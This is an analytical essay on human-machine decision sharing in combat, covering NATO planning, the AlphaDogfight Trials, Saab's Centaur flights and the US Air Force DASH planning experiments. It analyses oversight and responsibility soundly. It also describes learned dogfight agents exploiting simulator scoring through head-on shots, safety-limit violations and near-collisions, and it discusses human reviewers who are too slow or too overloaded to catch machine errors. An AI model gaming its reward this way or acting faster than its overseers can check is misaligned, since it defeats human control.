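# Shared human-machine decisions on tactics in combat, and who is responsible for them

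## How combat decisions are made, and how a machine can share in them

Armed forces now use software to help decide how to fight. Some programs propose whole plans to a headquarters. Others rank targets, manoeuvre an aircraft in a dogfight or change a drone attack while it is under way. People and machines share a decision when each contributes something that matters to the outcome. The soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers who write about such decisions disagree mostly about how people and machine divided the choice, what a person could have checked or refused, and who is responsible for the result.

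Sharing decisions with machines is fairly new at the level of command. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) describe a shift from using artificial intelligence inside single weapons to using it to plan and command whole operations. They report that software in Ukraine turns sensor and signal data into targeting suggestions and supply forecasts, and that the Israeli military has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to help nominate targets. Programs like these are called decision-support systems because they analyse, rank or recommend but formally leave the decision to a person. Much of the dispute is about whether that person's control is more than formal, since someone can have the power to decide but too little time or information to use it.

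### From a mission to a plan

In large units, the commander's staff usually does most of the planning, in a set order. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides the process into seven steps, from receiving the mission to writing the plan. NATO wrote the doctrine mainly for headquarters that run campaigns, but smaller units follow much the same logic.

Suppose a brigade receives an order to seize a bridge by dawn so that a division can cross the river behind it. The staff first works out what the order requires, what forces and time are available, and what restrictions apply. The commander states an intent, which is a short account of the operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. If the enemy blows up the bridge, a captain who knows that the purpose is to get the division across will look for a ford. The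 staff also asks higher authority for rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom soldiers may use force.

Small teams then draft courses of action. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out the mission, specifying which forces do what, where, when and with which weapons. The brigade might rush the bridge by road, or cross upstream in boats and take it from behind. NATO asks for the least predictable options that are still feasible. Each draft then has to pass five tests. It must be possible with the time and resources available, worth the likely casualties and damage, complete, suited to the mission, and different enough from the other drafts to make a comparison worthwhile. Ten variants of the road attack, for example, would give the commander almost no choice.

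The commander sees the drafts early and can strike some out or add others. Staff officers then test the remaining drafts in a war game, playing through a friendly action, the enemy's reaction and the counter-action, ideally once against the enemy's most likely plan and once against the most dangerous one. The staff compares the options by criteria the commander has set and recommends the one with the best chance of success at a level of risk and losses the commander will accept. The commander can accept the option, accept it with changes, merge it with another, or tell the staff to develop a new one. NATO also expects the commander to explain the choice, including the risks the commander has accepted, so there should be some record of who considered what.

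A commander does not have to accept the staff's answer. In *Joint Doctrine Home*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe joint doctrine as official advice and call the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations".

### Changing the plan once fighting starts

The US 9th Infantry Division arrived in Normandy on 10 June 1944. It seized bridgeheads across the river Douve on the 16th and reached the far coast of the peninsula on the 18th. By the 19th it had turned its front ninety degrees and was attacking north towards Cherbourg. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a US Army paper on large-scale combat operations, attributes this partly to combat experience and partly to a staff that planned the next operation during the current one. A modern American division splits that work between three groups of officers: one controls the present fight, another prepares the next,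 and a third plans further ahead. As a fight approaches, the staff refines a day-by-day plan into a timetable of two- or four-hour blocks.

NATO planners prepare some changes in advance. Branches are alternatives within a phase in case something goes better or worse than expected, and sequels are options for what comes after the phase. Planners tie both to decision points, the moments when they expect the commander to have to choose. For other changes, the US Army has a quicker method. According to *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, a commercial guide to the method from The Lightning Press, leaders in the middle of an operation look for a timely and effective solution within the commander's intent rather than the best one. They skip the formal comparison of options and may do much of the analysis in their heads.

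Junior officers adapt too. Most Western forces aspire to mission command, in which the superior sets the purpose and leaves subordinates wide freedom in how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites the American pilot and strategist John Boyd, who compared this to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent in return for room to take initiative.

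Staffs often don't plan the way the manuals prescribe. Harrell reports that in most of the large exercises army trainers observe, divisions do not analyse their courses of action at all, so the planners' rough concept goes straight into orders. This is the trainers' general impression of human staffs, given without counts. A planning program should therefore be compared with a hurried staff that leaves out the war game, and it might look good in that comparison. But a staff that has stopped testing its own options is unlikely to catch a bad one that came from software.

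### Four ways of sharing the decision

Boyd described combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Software can take part in any of these stages by filtering sensor data, highlighting a pattern on the commander's map, ranking options or steering a weapon. Even a program that only filters data influences the choice, because it affects what the commander sees. People and software can divide the deciding and acting in four ways.

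A machine has the smallest share in a decision when it only proposes options. For example, planning software might give a brigade staff six ways to take a bridge. The commander can compare them, pick one, change them or reject them all, but cannot easily check what the software left out. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that models built on historical data and fixed parameters may narrow the range of options people consider. An officer who never drafted any options will have trouble noticing that one is missing, such as an attack by boat.

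A program can also recommend a single action for a person to approve. For example, it might advise moving the reserve company to the northern ridge, and the battalion commander says yes or no. The commander can still question the reasons and check the facts behind them. But the screen shows no other option to compare the advice with, and a commander who refuses it has to find an alternative, perhaps in a minute or two. Both the menu and the single recommendation keep a human in the loop, meaning nothing happens until a person approves.

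With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. A ship's defensive system, for example, fires at incoming missiles unless the watch officer intervenes. The officer can stop only what he or she notices and understands in time. If the system takes two seconds to fire and the officer needs ten to decide, the officer has no practical veto over that shot. Human supervision may still be useful, since the officer can switch the whole system off when it starts to behave oddly.

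The machine has the most freedom when it adapts within limits that people set beforehand. Suppose a group of drones has orders to attack armoured vehicles inside a marked area before noon. When it loses two of its members, it divides the remaining targets and routes afresh without anyone approving the new arrangement. People do their checking earlier, when they review the boundaries of the area, the permitted kinds of target, the conditions for breaking off and the record of past tests. If the radio link holds, someone may still be able to call off the attack. This is much like mission command, with the drones in place of the junior officer. However, the drones have only the limits that somebody thought to write down, while the captain at the river understood why the brigade wanted the bridge and could have inferred from this what the order failed to mention.

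One operation can mix these forms. A commander may choose a plan from a menu and then launch drones that adapt freely in carrying it out. An arrangement can also shift from one form towards another without anyone changing the software. Writers most often attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine has missed. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats junior leaders under time pressure as especially prone to it, and concludes that the distinction between supporting a decision and automating it becomes unclear. Trabucco and Larsen add that the amount of data can overwhelm the people who are supposed to oversee the system. An officer with eighty recommendations to approve in an hour has forty-five seconds for each, and whether an approval counts as a decision depends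 on what the officer can find out in that time.

### Why a tactic is harder to check than a target

When a program marks a building as an ammunition store, its output is a claim about the present that an analyst can test by checking the image's date, comparing data from a second sensor or asking someone who knows the town. Such checks are part of the legal duty to take precautions in attack, which requires doing everything feasible to verify a target and limit harm to civilians. After a strike, investigators can often establish whether the claim was true.

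A proposal to cross upstream in boats, by contrast, amounts to a forecast that the enemy will keep his reserves near the bridge, will spot the boats too late and will react too slowly. Nobody can check that forecast when the commander approves the plan, because the events haven't happened yet. The outcome also depends partly on an opponent who is trying to be hard to predict.

Staff officers can still check the factual parts of a tactic, such as whether the brigade has enough boats, how fast the river runs and whether the plan respects the rules of engagement. A plan that gets these wrong should be rejected, whether a person or a machine produced it. These checks don't settle the plan's central forecast. War games help staffs explore it, but NATO cautions that their results "do not validate or invalidate" a course of action and wants staffs to treat them as signs of risk and opportunity.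 It gives a similar caution about mathematical models, whose results are only as good as their assumptions.

More computing power does not remove the difficulty. Many tactical programs are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest score. Such a program may have fought a simulated enemy a million times, so its tactics are well tested against that enemy. How well they work in real combat depends on how closely the simulated enemy resembles the real one.

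Hindsight is also of limited help. A brigade that took the bridge by boat and lost forty soldiers never learns how many it would have lost attacking by road. Luck can make a sound plan fail or a poor one succeed, so a single result is weak evidence of whether the commander should have refused the advice. It is usually easier to show that someone should have caught a false target.

The contrast is not perfectly sharp. Most plans contain targets, and Lavender, as Trabucco and Larsen describe it, helps to identify combatants from patterns in their behaviour, which is itself an uncertain inference. Still, whether a man is a fighter is already a fact at the moment of the strike, even if it is hard to find out, while whether the enemy will take the bait is not settled until he acts.

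### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the brigade commander approved a program's advice to shell a wood before the assault, and the shells killed a family sheltering there. People will ask who was responsible, but they may mean different things by the question.

Some people will use "responsible" to mean that something helped cause the deaths. The program's output did, and so did the commander's approval, the gun crew's fire and the sensor's failure to detect the family. A machine can be responsible in this sense, just as a faulty brake can.

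Others will mean duty, that is, whose job it was to make sure the attack was sound. Armies assign that duty in advance, by rank and appointment, and here it belonged to the commander. When officials say that a human being always remains responsible, they are often talking about duty. Their statement may be true whether or not that person did anything wrong.

Blame is a moral judgement that depends on what a person knew, could have found out and could have done. A commander who had forty-five seconds to decide and a map showing an empty wood held the full duty, but may deserve little blame. An engineer who knew that the sensor failed under trees and kept quiet may deserve a lot of blame, despite never having held a command. Some philosophers think that a machine can cause a wrong for which no person can fairly be blamed, which they call a responsibility gap.

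Courts decide legal liability by their own tests. For example, under the rule of command responsibility, a superior is liable for subordinates' crimes if he or she knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Legal liability and moral blame often fall on the same person, but they need not. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that a court can convict a commander but not a robot. It concedes that the public may be irrational in forgiving human errors more readily than a machine's, but still defends the demand for an accountable person, arguing that people need protection from arbitrary acts of the state.

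Many proposals for regulating these systems would require meaningful human control, which is control strong enough that the outcome reflects human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood the system. The commander at the river had the authority to refuse the shelling, but whether he had meaningful control depends on what he knew about the sensor and what he could have learned in the time he had.

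## Fighter aircraft: manoeuvres learned in simulation

In a dogfight, a close-range battle between fighter aircraft, pilots normally try to get behind the opponent, where they can shoot without being shot at. In August 2020, a computer program flying a simulated F-16 against an experienced American pilot instead turned straight towards him and attacked as the two jets approached each other. It won all five fights. The program had learned this tactic by trial and error, without an engineer writing it in. A pilot who has to rely on such software would want to know whether the tactic was a real discovery about air combat or a trick that worked only in the simulator.

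### How software learns a manoeuvre

The program was trained by reinforcement learning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Lockheed Martin used the same method to build the runner-up in that contest. At each step, the simulator passes the program a state, a list of numbers describing the situation. For the Lockheed Martin program, the state included the position, velocity and attitude of both aircraft and the damage each had taken. The program responds with an action, in this case settings for the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder, fifty times per simulated second. The simulator then calculates where both jets go next and returns a reward, a number that is high when the fight is going well by the measure the engineers chose.

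The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. An untrained policy moves the controls more or less at random, and training adjusts it so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. The goal is the highest expected discounted sum of rewards, that is, the highest average value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Lockheed team set γ at 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts for about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. A reward ten seconds ahead counts for less than 1 per cent as much, so this kind of training favours quick results.

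An untrained program that moves the controls at random will rarely point its jet's nose at another, so it may never earn the reward for a hit. Engineers often add smaller rewards for steps that experts consider useful, such as closing in from behind, a method called reward shaping. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' account of the contest, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that shaping tends to encourage unintended behaviour. For their own programs, they preferred to start with easy tasks and gradually make them harder.

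The learning program also needs opponents. In self-play, it trains against stored copies of its earlier versions and faces the stronger ones more often. Once it wins often enough, it is added to the store, and the next version starts training against it. Heron Systems, the small company that built the winning program, used a league of 102 different agents (programs that act) and trained for about five weeks. All of those opponents flew in the same simulator, and an agent can become extremely hard to beat there without ever encountering anything the simulator's designers left out.

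Training raises the score by any route the simulator permits, and the Lockheed agent shows how directly the score can shape tactics. The agent had three policies for flying the jet and a fourth that switched between them. The engineers rewarded one of the three for getting behind the opponent's tail. For the other two, they dropped that reward and mainly rewarded pointing the nose at the opponent. Those two learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, which Pope and colleagues attribute to the missing reward. The engineers also started the policies from different positions, so the reward wasn't the only difference between them. A human pilot wants to survive and fears collisions, but only the score and the simulated physics shape what the agent learns. If a near miss carries no penalty and leads to a better shot, training will produce near misses.

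### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. It hired the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to build the simulator and run the contest, and chose eight teams, ranging from a university institute to Lockheed Martin. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly. By January, pilots thought some of them were doing something like basic fighter manoeuvres, according to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final. The final ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four played a knockout on the third. Heron's agent, Falco, beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4 and then fought the human pilot.

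In the simulation, an aircraft did damage automatically, with no need to time a shot, whenever its opponent was within one degree of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. With d as the distance in feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 and 0 at 3,000. Because the formula has no term for direction, a hit from the front did as much damage as one from behind at the same distance.

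The pilot, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign Banger, had graduated from the US Air Force's weapons instructor course and flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours. The Center for Public Integrity reported that he lost 5–0 without firing a shot. Falco won the first four fights quickly, with accurate shots as the jets first met. In the fifth, Banger survived the early passes and took the fight down towards the minimum altitude. This was sensible, because Heron's agents had earlier broken through that floor in almost half of their defensive fights, but Heron had since corrected this fault through training. The rules gave Banger one advantage, because only he could learn between rounds.

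Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's program. The agent took shots head-on and from the side.

Safety rules keep American pilots from training to fight this way. The rules forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and taking gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, where 180 would be head-on. The simulator enforced neither limit. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, said both aircraft "were violating routinely", and Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision.

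The simulator also gave Falco the exact position and motion of both jets, without the error that real sensors add. Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls while sitting in a chair, so he did not feel the physical strain of hard turns.

### A discovery or a product of the simulator

Banger thought Falco had exploited real habits that pilots learn from the training rules. He said these habits might make him uncomfortable flying where he could hit something or taking a shot from the front. He would presumably carry them into a war, where an enemy would not have to keep the distance that American training rules require. He added that in combat he would "love to have" an autonomous aircraft take the shot from the front for him. Javorsek set a lower standard, and would count the trials a success if they had convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making intelligent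 and creative decisions.

DeMay and colleagues concede that the agents won with "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Pope and colleagues put imperfect and partial information first among the things they wanted to add to the simulator before moving to real aircraft. The Center for Public Integrity objected to the tactic itself, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage, and the engine can suck in the metal.

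The opening Falco found was probably real, then, but the simulation made it unrealistically easy to exploit. At 2,000 feet, one degree is about 35 feet, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. An agent that knows its opponent's exact position can keep its nose within that margin, but one relying on a radar estimate that is off by a few dozen feet may miss, and would then have flown into a near-collision for nothing. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited many of the wins over Lockheed to fractions of a second when only Falco had its opponent in the cone. Sensor error would greatly reduce such a small advantage.

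The Lockheed team discovered by accident that a learned tactic can be fragile. When they ran their agent on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about one part in a million. At fifty decisions a second, these differences accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the later decimal places during training. Only the rounding had changed in the simulation, whereas a real aircraft differs from its model in weight, wind, wear and sensor delay. A rerun with noisy data and a penalty for flying through debris would have tested Falco's idea better than another hundred victories under the original rules.

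Even a perfect simulator could not settle whether a head-on attack is a good tactic, because that depends partly on how much the loss of the attacking aircraft matters. A commander might gladly trade a drone for an enemy fighter, but would be much less willing to trade a jet with a pilot in it. In NATO's planning process, the commander decides what losses to accept. The organisers' damage formula in the trials gave no weight to losing one's own aircraft, which did no harm in a contest where nobody could die. But whoever writes the scoring formula for a weapon would be making part of the commander's decision, perhaps years before the fight and without realising it.

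### From the simulator into real aircraft

The trials led into a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which put learned agents into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023 the X-62A flew fully autonomously in a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* reports that the two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Test pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off but did not need to. The Air Force did not disclose who won.

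These flights showed that a learned agent could fight safely near another real jet, a large step from agents that could barely stay in the air four years earlier. They provide little evidence about Falco's tactic, because the jets in the closest reported pass were twenty times as far apart as those in the closest passes in the trials. The safety pilots had a demanding human-on-the-loop role. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, the jets covered the last 2,000 feet in little more than a second. A safety pilot could stop a run that looked wrong from a distance, but probably not one that went wrong at the end. Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft in May 2024, which is better evidence of official confidence than of how well the software fights.

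On 28 May 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew one of its standard fighters, the Gripen E, with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. On 3 June it tested Centaur against a real, crewed Gripen D. These were fights beyond visual range, in which aircraft find each other by radar and fire missiles before the pilots can see one another. Saab (2025) announced that the Gripen E "gave control to Centaur", which carried out complex manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire. The testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs they cut off the data from outside command and control.

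The weapons were simulated and a radar aircraft supported both sides, according to *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (TWZ, 2025). Nordic Defence Sector reported that a safety pilot in the Gripen E stood ready to take over. Like Falco, Centaur had learned by reinforcement learning, and GovConExec cites Helsing's figure of more than 500,000 simulated flight hours. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told European Security & Defence (2025) that work on the aircraft began in earnest in April and that the jet took off with the agent eight weeks later.

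Centaur's flights used the jet's own sensors against a live opponent, which removes Falco's biggest advantage and makes them a more realistic test than anything in the 2020 contest. The results are still hard to judge, because Saab described the flights as a success but gave no count of wins and losses. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human would beat an opponent with such an agent, and expected the number of pilots with a chance of winning to shrink quickly. He may well be right, but his employer has a commercial interest, and Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reports that Saab also owns 5 per cent of Helsing.

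### What a pilot can judge about a cue to fire

In the Gripen, Centaur chose the manoeuvres while the pilot watched, ready to take back the controls, so a human was on the loop for the flying. Centaur also chose when to recommend a shot, but the pilot decided whether to fire, which kept a human in the loop for the weapon. "The pilot is still the commander of the aircraft," said Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business.

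Suppose that Centaur has climbed, turned north and closed on a radar contact, and the cue to fire appears. The pilot can check whether the contact is hostile, whether the rules of engagement allow the shot, and whether a friendly aircraft or an airliner is nearby. Perhaps the pilot can also see whether the target is within the missile's range. These checks matter most for avoiding an unlawful or mistaken killing, and the pilot can make them without understanding why the agent turned north.

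As with the brigade's river crossing, the timing of the shot depends on a forecast of how the enemy will react, which the pilot cannot check. Refusing the cue can also be dangerous, depending on the earlier manoeuvres. If the agent closed the distance on the assumption that the pilot would fire, a pilot who holds back may be left within range of the enemy's missiles, with no shot in the air and little time to turn. The right to refuse the shot therefore gives the pilot less control when the agent has chosen the aircraft's position.

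Segertoft thinks the arrangement helps by giving the pilot "free brain power" for other things. But a pilot who spends that attention elsewhere has followed less of the approach and knows less when the cue appears, which makes automation bias more likely. The published results of the Swedish flights cover only the agent's flying and not how well pilots judged its cues. Researchers could usefully test that judgement by mixing some bad cues in with the good ones, counting how many the pilots refused, and recording how the pilots fared afterwards.

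Responsibility is divided in a similar way. As commander of the aircraft, the pilot has a duty to make sure that a shot is lawful, and would deserve blame for firing at an airliner that a glance at the display would have revealed. But if Centaur flew the jet into a trap because an enemy missile was more capable than the one in its simulator, the blame would fall mainly on the people who built the model, tested the agent and cleared it for use.

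### Where the agents stand in late 2026

Saab now has its own agents and continues to work with Helsing on Centaur. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that the company has flown its agents on a Gripen E for about two years, on tasks such as denying an area to the enemy and assessing battle damage. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) reports that in one set of trials an agent controlled the jet by itself in fights beyond visual range. Nilsson told journalists on 30 October that the agents were ready for operational deployment, and that the only delay was the time the Swedish air force and procurement agency needed to absorb them, which he put at "months, or single digits of years".

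An air force that takes its time over this may be doing the most important part of the work, because its pilots have to learn when to distrust the agents, and the manufacturer cannot do that for them. The Gripen's design helps somewhat. It separates mission software from the functions that keep the aircraft flying, so a bad tactical program should not be able to corrupt the flight controls, though it can still choose a bad tactic.

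At a new centre in Linköping, Saab can simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its old machines took to do so 1,200 times. This will make the agents better at whatever the simulator contains and should expose rare failures sooner. But if the simulator has an enemy missile's range wrong, the agents will train on that error in every run.

The US Air Force is putting similar software into Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones meant to fly with crewed fighters. In July 2026 one of these, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Air Force Materiel Command stressed that people kept oversight of the weapon's release. In early October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the air for the first time. The pilot gave high-level tactical directives, and the drone's software carried out the manoeuvres and simulated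 combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). By December four of the drones were taking part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

Sweden is looking at the same combination. Its deputy air chief, Brigadier General Niclas Magnusson, told Breaking Defense (2026) that he expects mixed squadrons of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, though not for a few years. Saab's proposed drone, the A3, could enter service within ten years if the government decides to go ahead.

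The F-22 pilot chooses the drone's task but has less information about how it is flying than the pilot of the Gripen. He has his own aircraft to fly, and he cannot feel the drone turn or take over its controls if a manoeuvre looks wrong. He may also have to get used to more than one style of flying. In February, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reported that the Air Force was still choosing between autonomy software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, and that its two candidate drones were meant to work with different software. The same directive could therefore produce different manoeuvres from two drones that look identical, or from one drone before and after an update. However, nobody is aboard the drone, so if it flies head-on at an enemy and into the wreckage, as Falco might have done, the Air Force loses a machine, which some commanders will accept.

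## The US Air Force planning experiments of 2025 and 2026

Before an F-22 pilot can direct a drone, someone has to match aircraft, weapons and sensors to targets. In the US Air Force, air battle managers do much of this work, following the fight on screens and directing the pilots in it. Since April 2025, the service has invited software companies to Las Vegas to build tools that draft options for the battle managers, in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

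Each early sprint addressed one small part of a battle manager's job. The parts come from a model that divides command into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. A battle manager decides what to do about something that has appeared on the screen, then which weapon suits it best, then what else the attack needs, such as tankers, jammers or a reconnaissance aircraft. Only the last of these decisions produces something close to what a NATO staff would recognise as a full course of action.

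A sprint lasts two weeks. The battle managers first work through a simulated fight with the tools from their home stations, which gives the Air Force a baseline. Programmers watch them, write software and test it in similar fights while the airmen comment. Analysts can then compare the software's output with what people produced alone, or compare people who have the tool with people who don't. Only the second comparison measures a shared decision, and most of the numbers the Air Force has released don't come from it.

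Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force's public affairs staff in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that in the sprint of April 2025 battle managers went through one combat scenario unaided and then faced similar ones with the new tools. The average decision time of people and software together fell seven-fold. Practice may explain some of this, because the airmen always had the tools in the later runs, but practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The colonel in charge said that the machines' errors were on par with human error. This compares the software with people and does not show whether the two together made fewer mistakes than people alone.

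### Ten plans in eight seconds

In DASH-2, in July 2025, six companies and a team of military programmers each built a tool to find the best available weapon system for an already identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) quotes Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, on why this is slow for people. A hard task may require one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link, and the battle manager has to find all of them together.

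The best-known figures come from Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the series, who told reporters that people working by traditional methods wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times as fast, taking 0.8 seconds per plan compared with 320. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times as fast. The two officers were probably timing different things, since a sixteen-fold cut would reduce 16 minutes to one minute, not eight seconds. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

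All of these figures compare software with people. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes final demonstrations that compared people working alone with people using the tools, measuring speed, quantity and quality. This was the right design for studying a shared decision. But the published numbers measure the machines' output, not how many of the 300 options a battle manager read or whether the plan he chose was better than the one he would have written himself.

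### How accurate the plans were

According to the same official release, the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Within days, Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the target's heat from the sensor. "Hallucination" is the wrong word for this error, because the program failed to account for the cloud and did not invent anything.

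Both accounts could be true, because "on par" means on par with people, who may also have made many mistakes. One company's tool produced valid recommendations about 70 per cent of the time. Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent, but that figure is an estimate, not a test result.

At the same error rate, software also produces far more bad plans than people do, because it writes so many more. If both get 30 per cent of their plans wrong, a crew that writes three plans for each of 20 problems will have 18 bad ones among its 60, while software that writes 6,000 will have 1,800. The software's mistakes are also likely to resemble one another. A program without weather data will overlook the cloud in every plan it writes, whereas if one tired airman forgets it, the airman beside him may remember. So a battle manager would have learned very little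 from the official claim, even if it was accurate, about the plans on his screen. Claude's description was more useful to him, and Claude drew the obvious conclusion that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

### The best tool and the typical crew

In September 2025 the Air Force moved on to complete courses of action in DASH-3, joined by Canadian and British participants. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or finding somewhere to land for aircraft whose base had been hit, to stranger ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people wrote. The people took around 19 minutes, while the software could produce a plan in under a minute.

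This again compares machines with people. Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the battle managers problems outside their normal training, with an hour to solve them. The problems covered air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum, but most of the battle managers knew only air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. A crew of specialists on a familiar problem would surely have done better than 48 per cent, though nobody can say by how much.

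The organisers also deliberately put the crews under stress, which had no effect on the software. This is a weaker objection, since an enemy would do the same. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, from the commander's intent to tables of how well each missile and jammer worked, but the people forgot or misremembered parts of it when they had to act. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The software would also have this advantage in a real headquarters.

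The preparation of the data is a more serious problem for the comparison. The company behind the 97 per cent had put all the data into a common form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written parts of the briefing into a format its program could use, while the battle managers worked from the original pages. In a war, missile stocks, weather and rules of engagement keep changing, so somebody would have to repeat that preparation, perhaps hourly and under fire. The 97 per cent therefore reflects the work of both the program and its developers, and does not show how the program would have done with unprepared data.

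The scores the Air Force reported are also mismatched, because it gave the best tool's score and the people's typical score. The best of several tools or crews will beat the average one, so a fair comparison would use the best of both or the average of both.

The test only partly covered weather, which the tools had handled badly in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Ohlund told Henley that weather "wasn't a primary focus" of the experiment, while Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that including it was important. Either way, the 97 per cent is weak evidence that the developers had fixed the fault.

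The Air Force has not reported playing out any of the plans against an enemy who could respond, so the score does not test the forecast each plan relies on.

The tools did only one of the 13 steps that lead to a plan a crew can execute, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The other 12 steps matter because an error in any of them can spoil the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time, that errors are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one. The chance that all 13 succeed is then 0.97¹³, or about 67 per cent. Human review between the steps would raise that figure if the reviewers could find the errors.

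Fatigue and tidy data are unlikely to explain the whole 49-point gap. When the data are clean and the problem is new to the crew, the best of these tools probably drafts better plans than the crew. The experiment did not establish how good the plans are when the crew uses the tool.

### Reviewing more plans than anyone can read

Claude's answer to bad plans was to have a person check them. If a battle manager spent 30 seconds on each of the 6,000 solutions that one DASH-2 tool produced in an hour, reading them all would take 50 hours.

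In practice, because the tools ranked their options, the battle manager might read only the top three for each of the 20 problems, which is 60 plans and half an hour of reading. Nobody would then see the other 5,940 plans because of where the program ranked them. If the program ranks infrared weapons too high because it lacks weather data, all three top plans may share the fault while a sound one is ranked fortieth. Senior Airman Besner Carranza told DefenseScoop that the software often gave reasons for its rankings. These reasons help when the program has weighted a factor badly, but much less when it has left one out, because the battle manager has to notice that a reason is missing.

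The other illustration concerns how much checking achieves. Let *v* be the share of proposals that are valid and *c* the share of invalid ones that reviewers catch, and assume that reviewers never reject a valid plan. Then the share of accepted plans that are invalid is

(1 − v)(1 − c) / [v + (1 − v)(1 − c)]

Suppose reviewers accept every valid plan and catch half of the invalid ones. If 97 of every 100 proposed plans are valid, the reviewers accept those 97 and an average of 1.5 invalid ones, so about 1.5 per cent of the accepted plans are invalid. If a weaker tool produces only 70 valid plans per 100, the same reviewers accept those 70 and 15 invalid ones, and the invalid share rises to about 18 per cent. To bring that share down to 1.5 per cent, they would have to catch about 96 per cent of the weaker tool's invalid plans.

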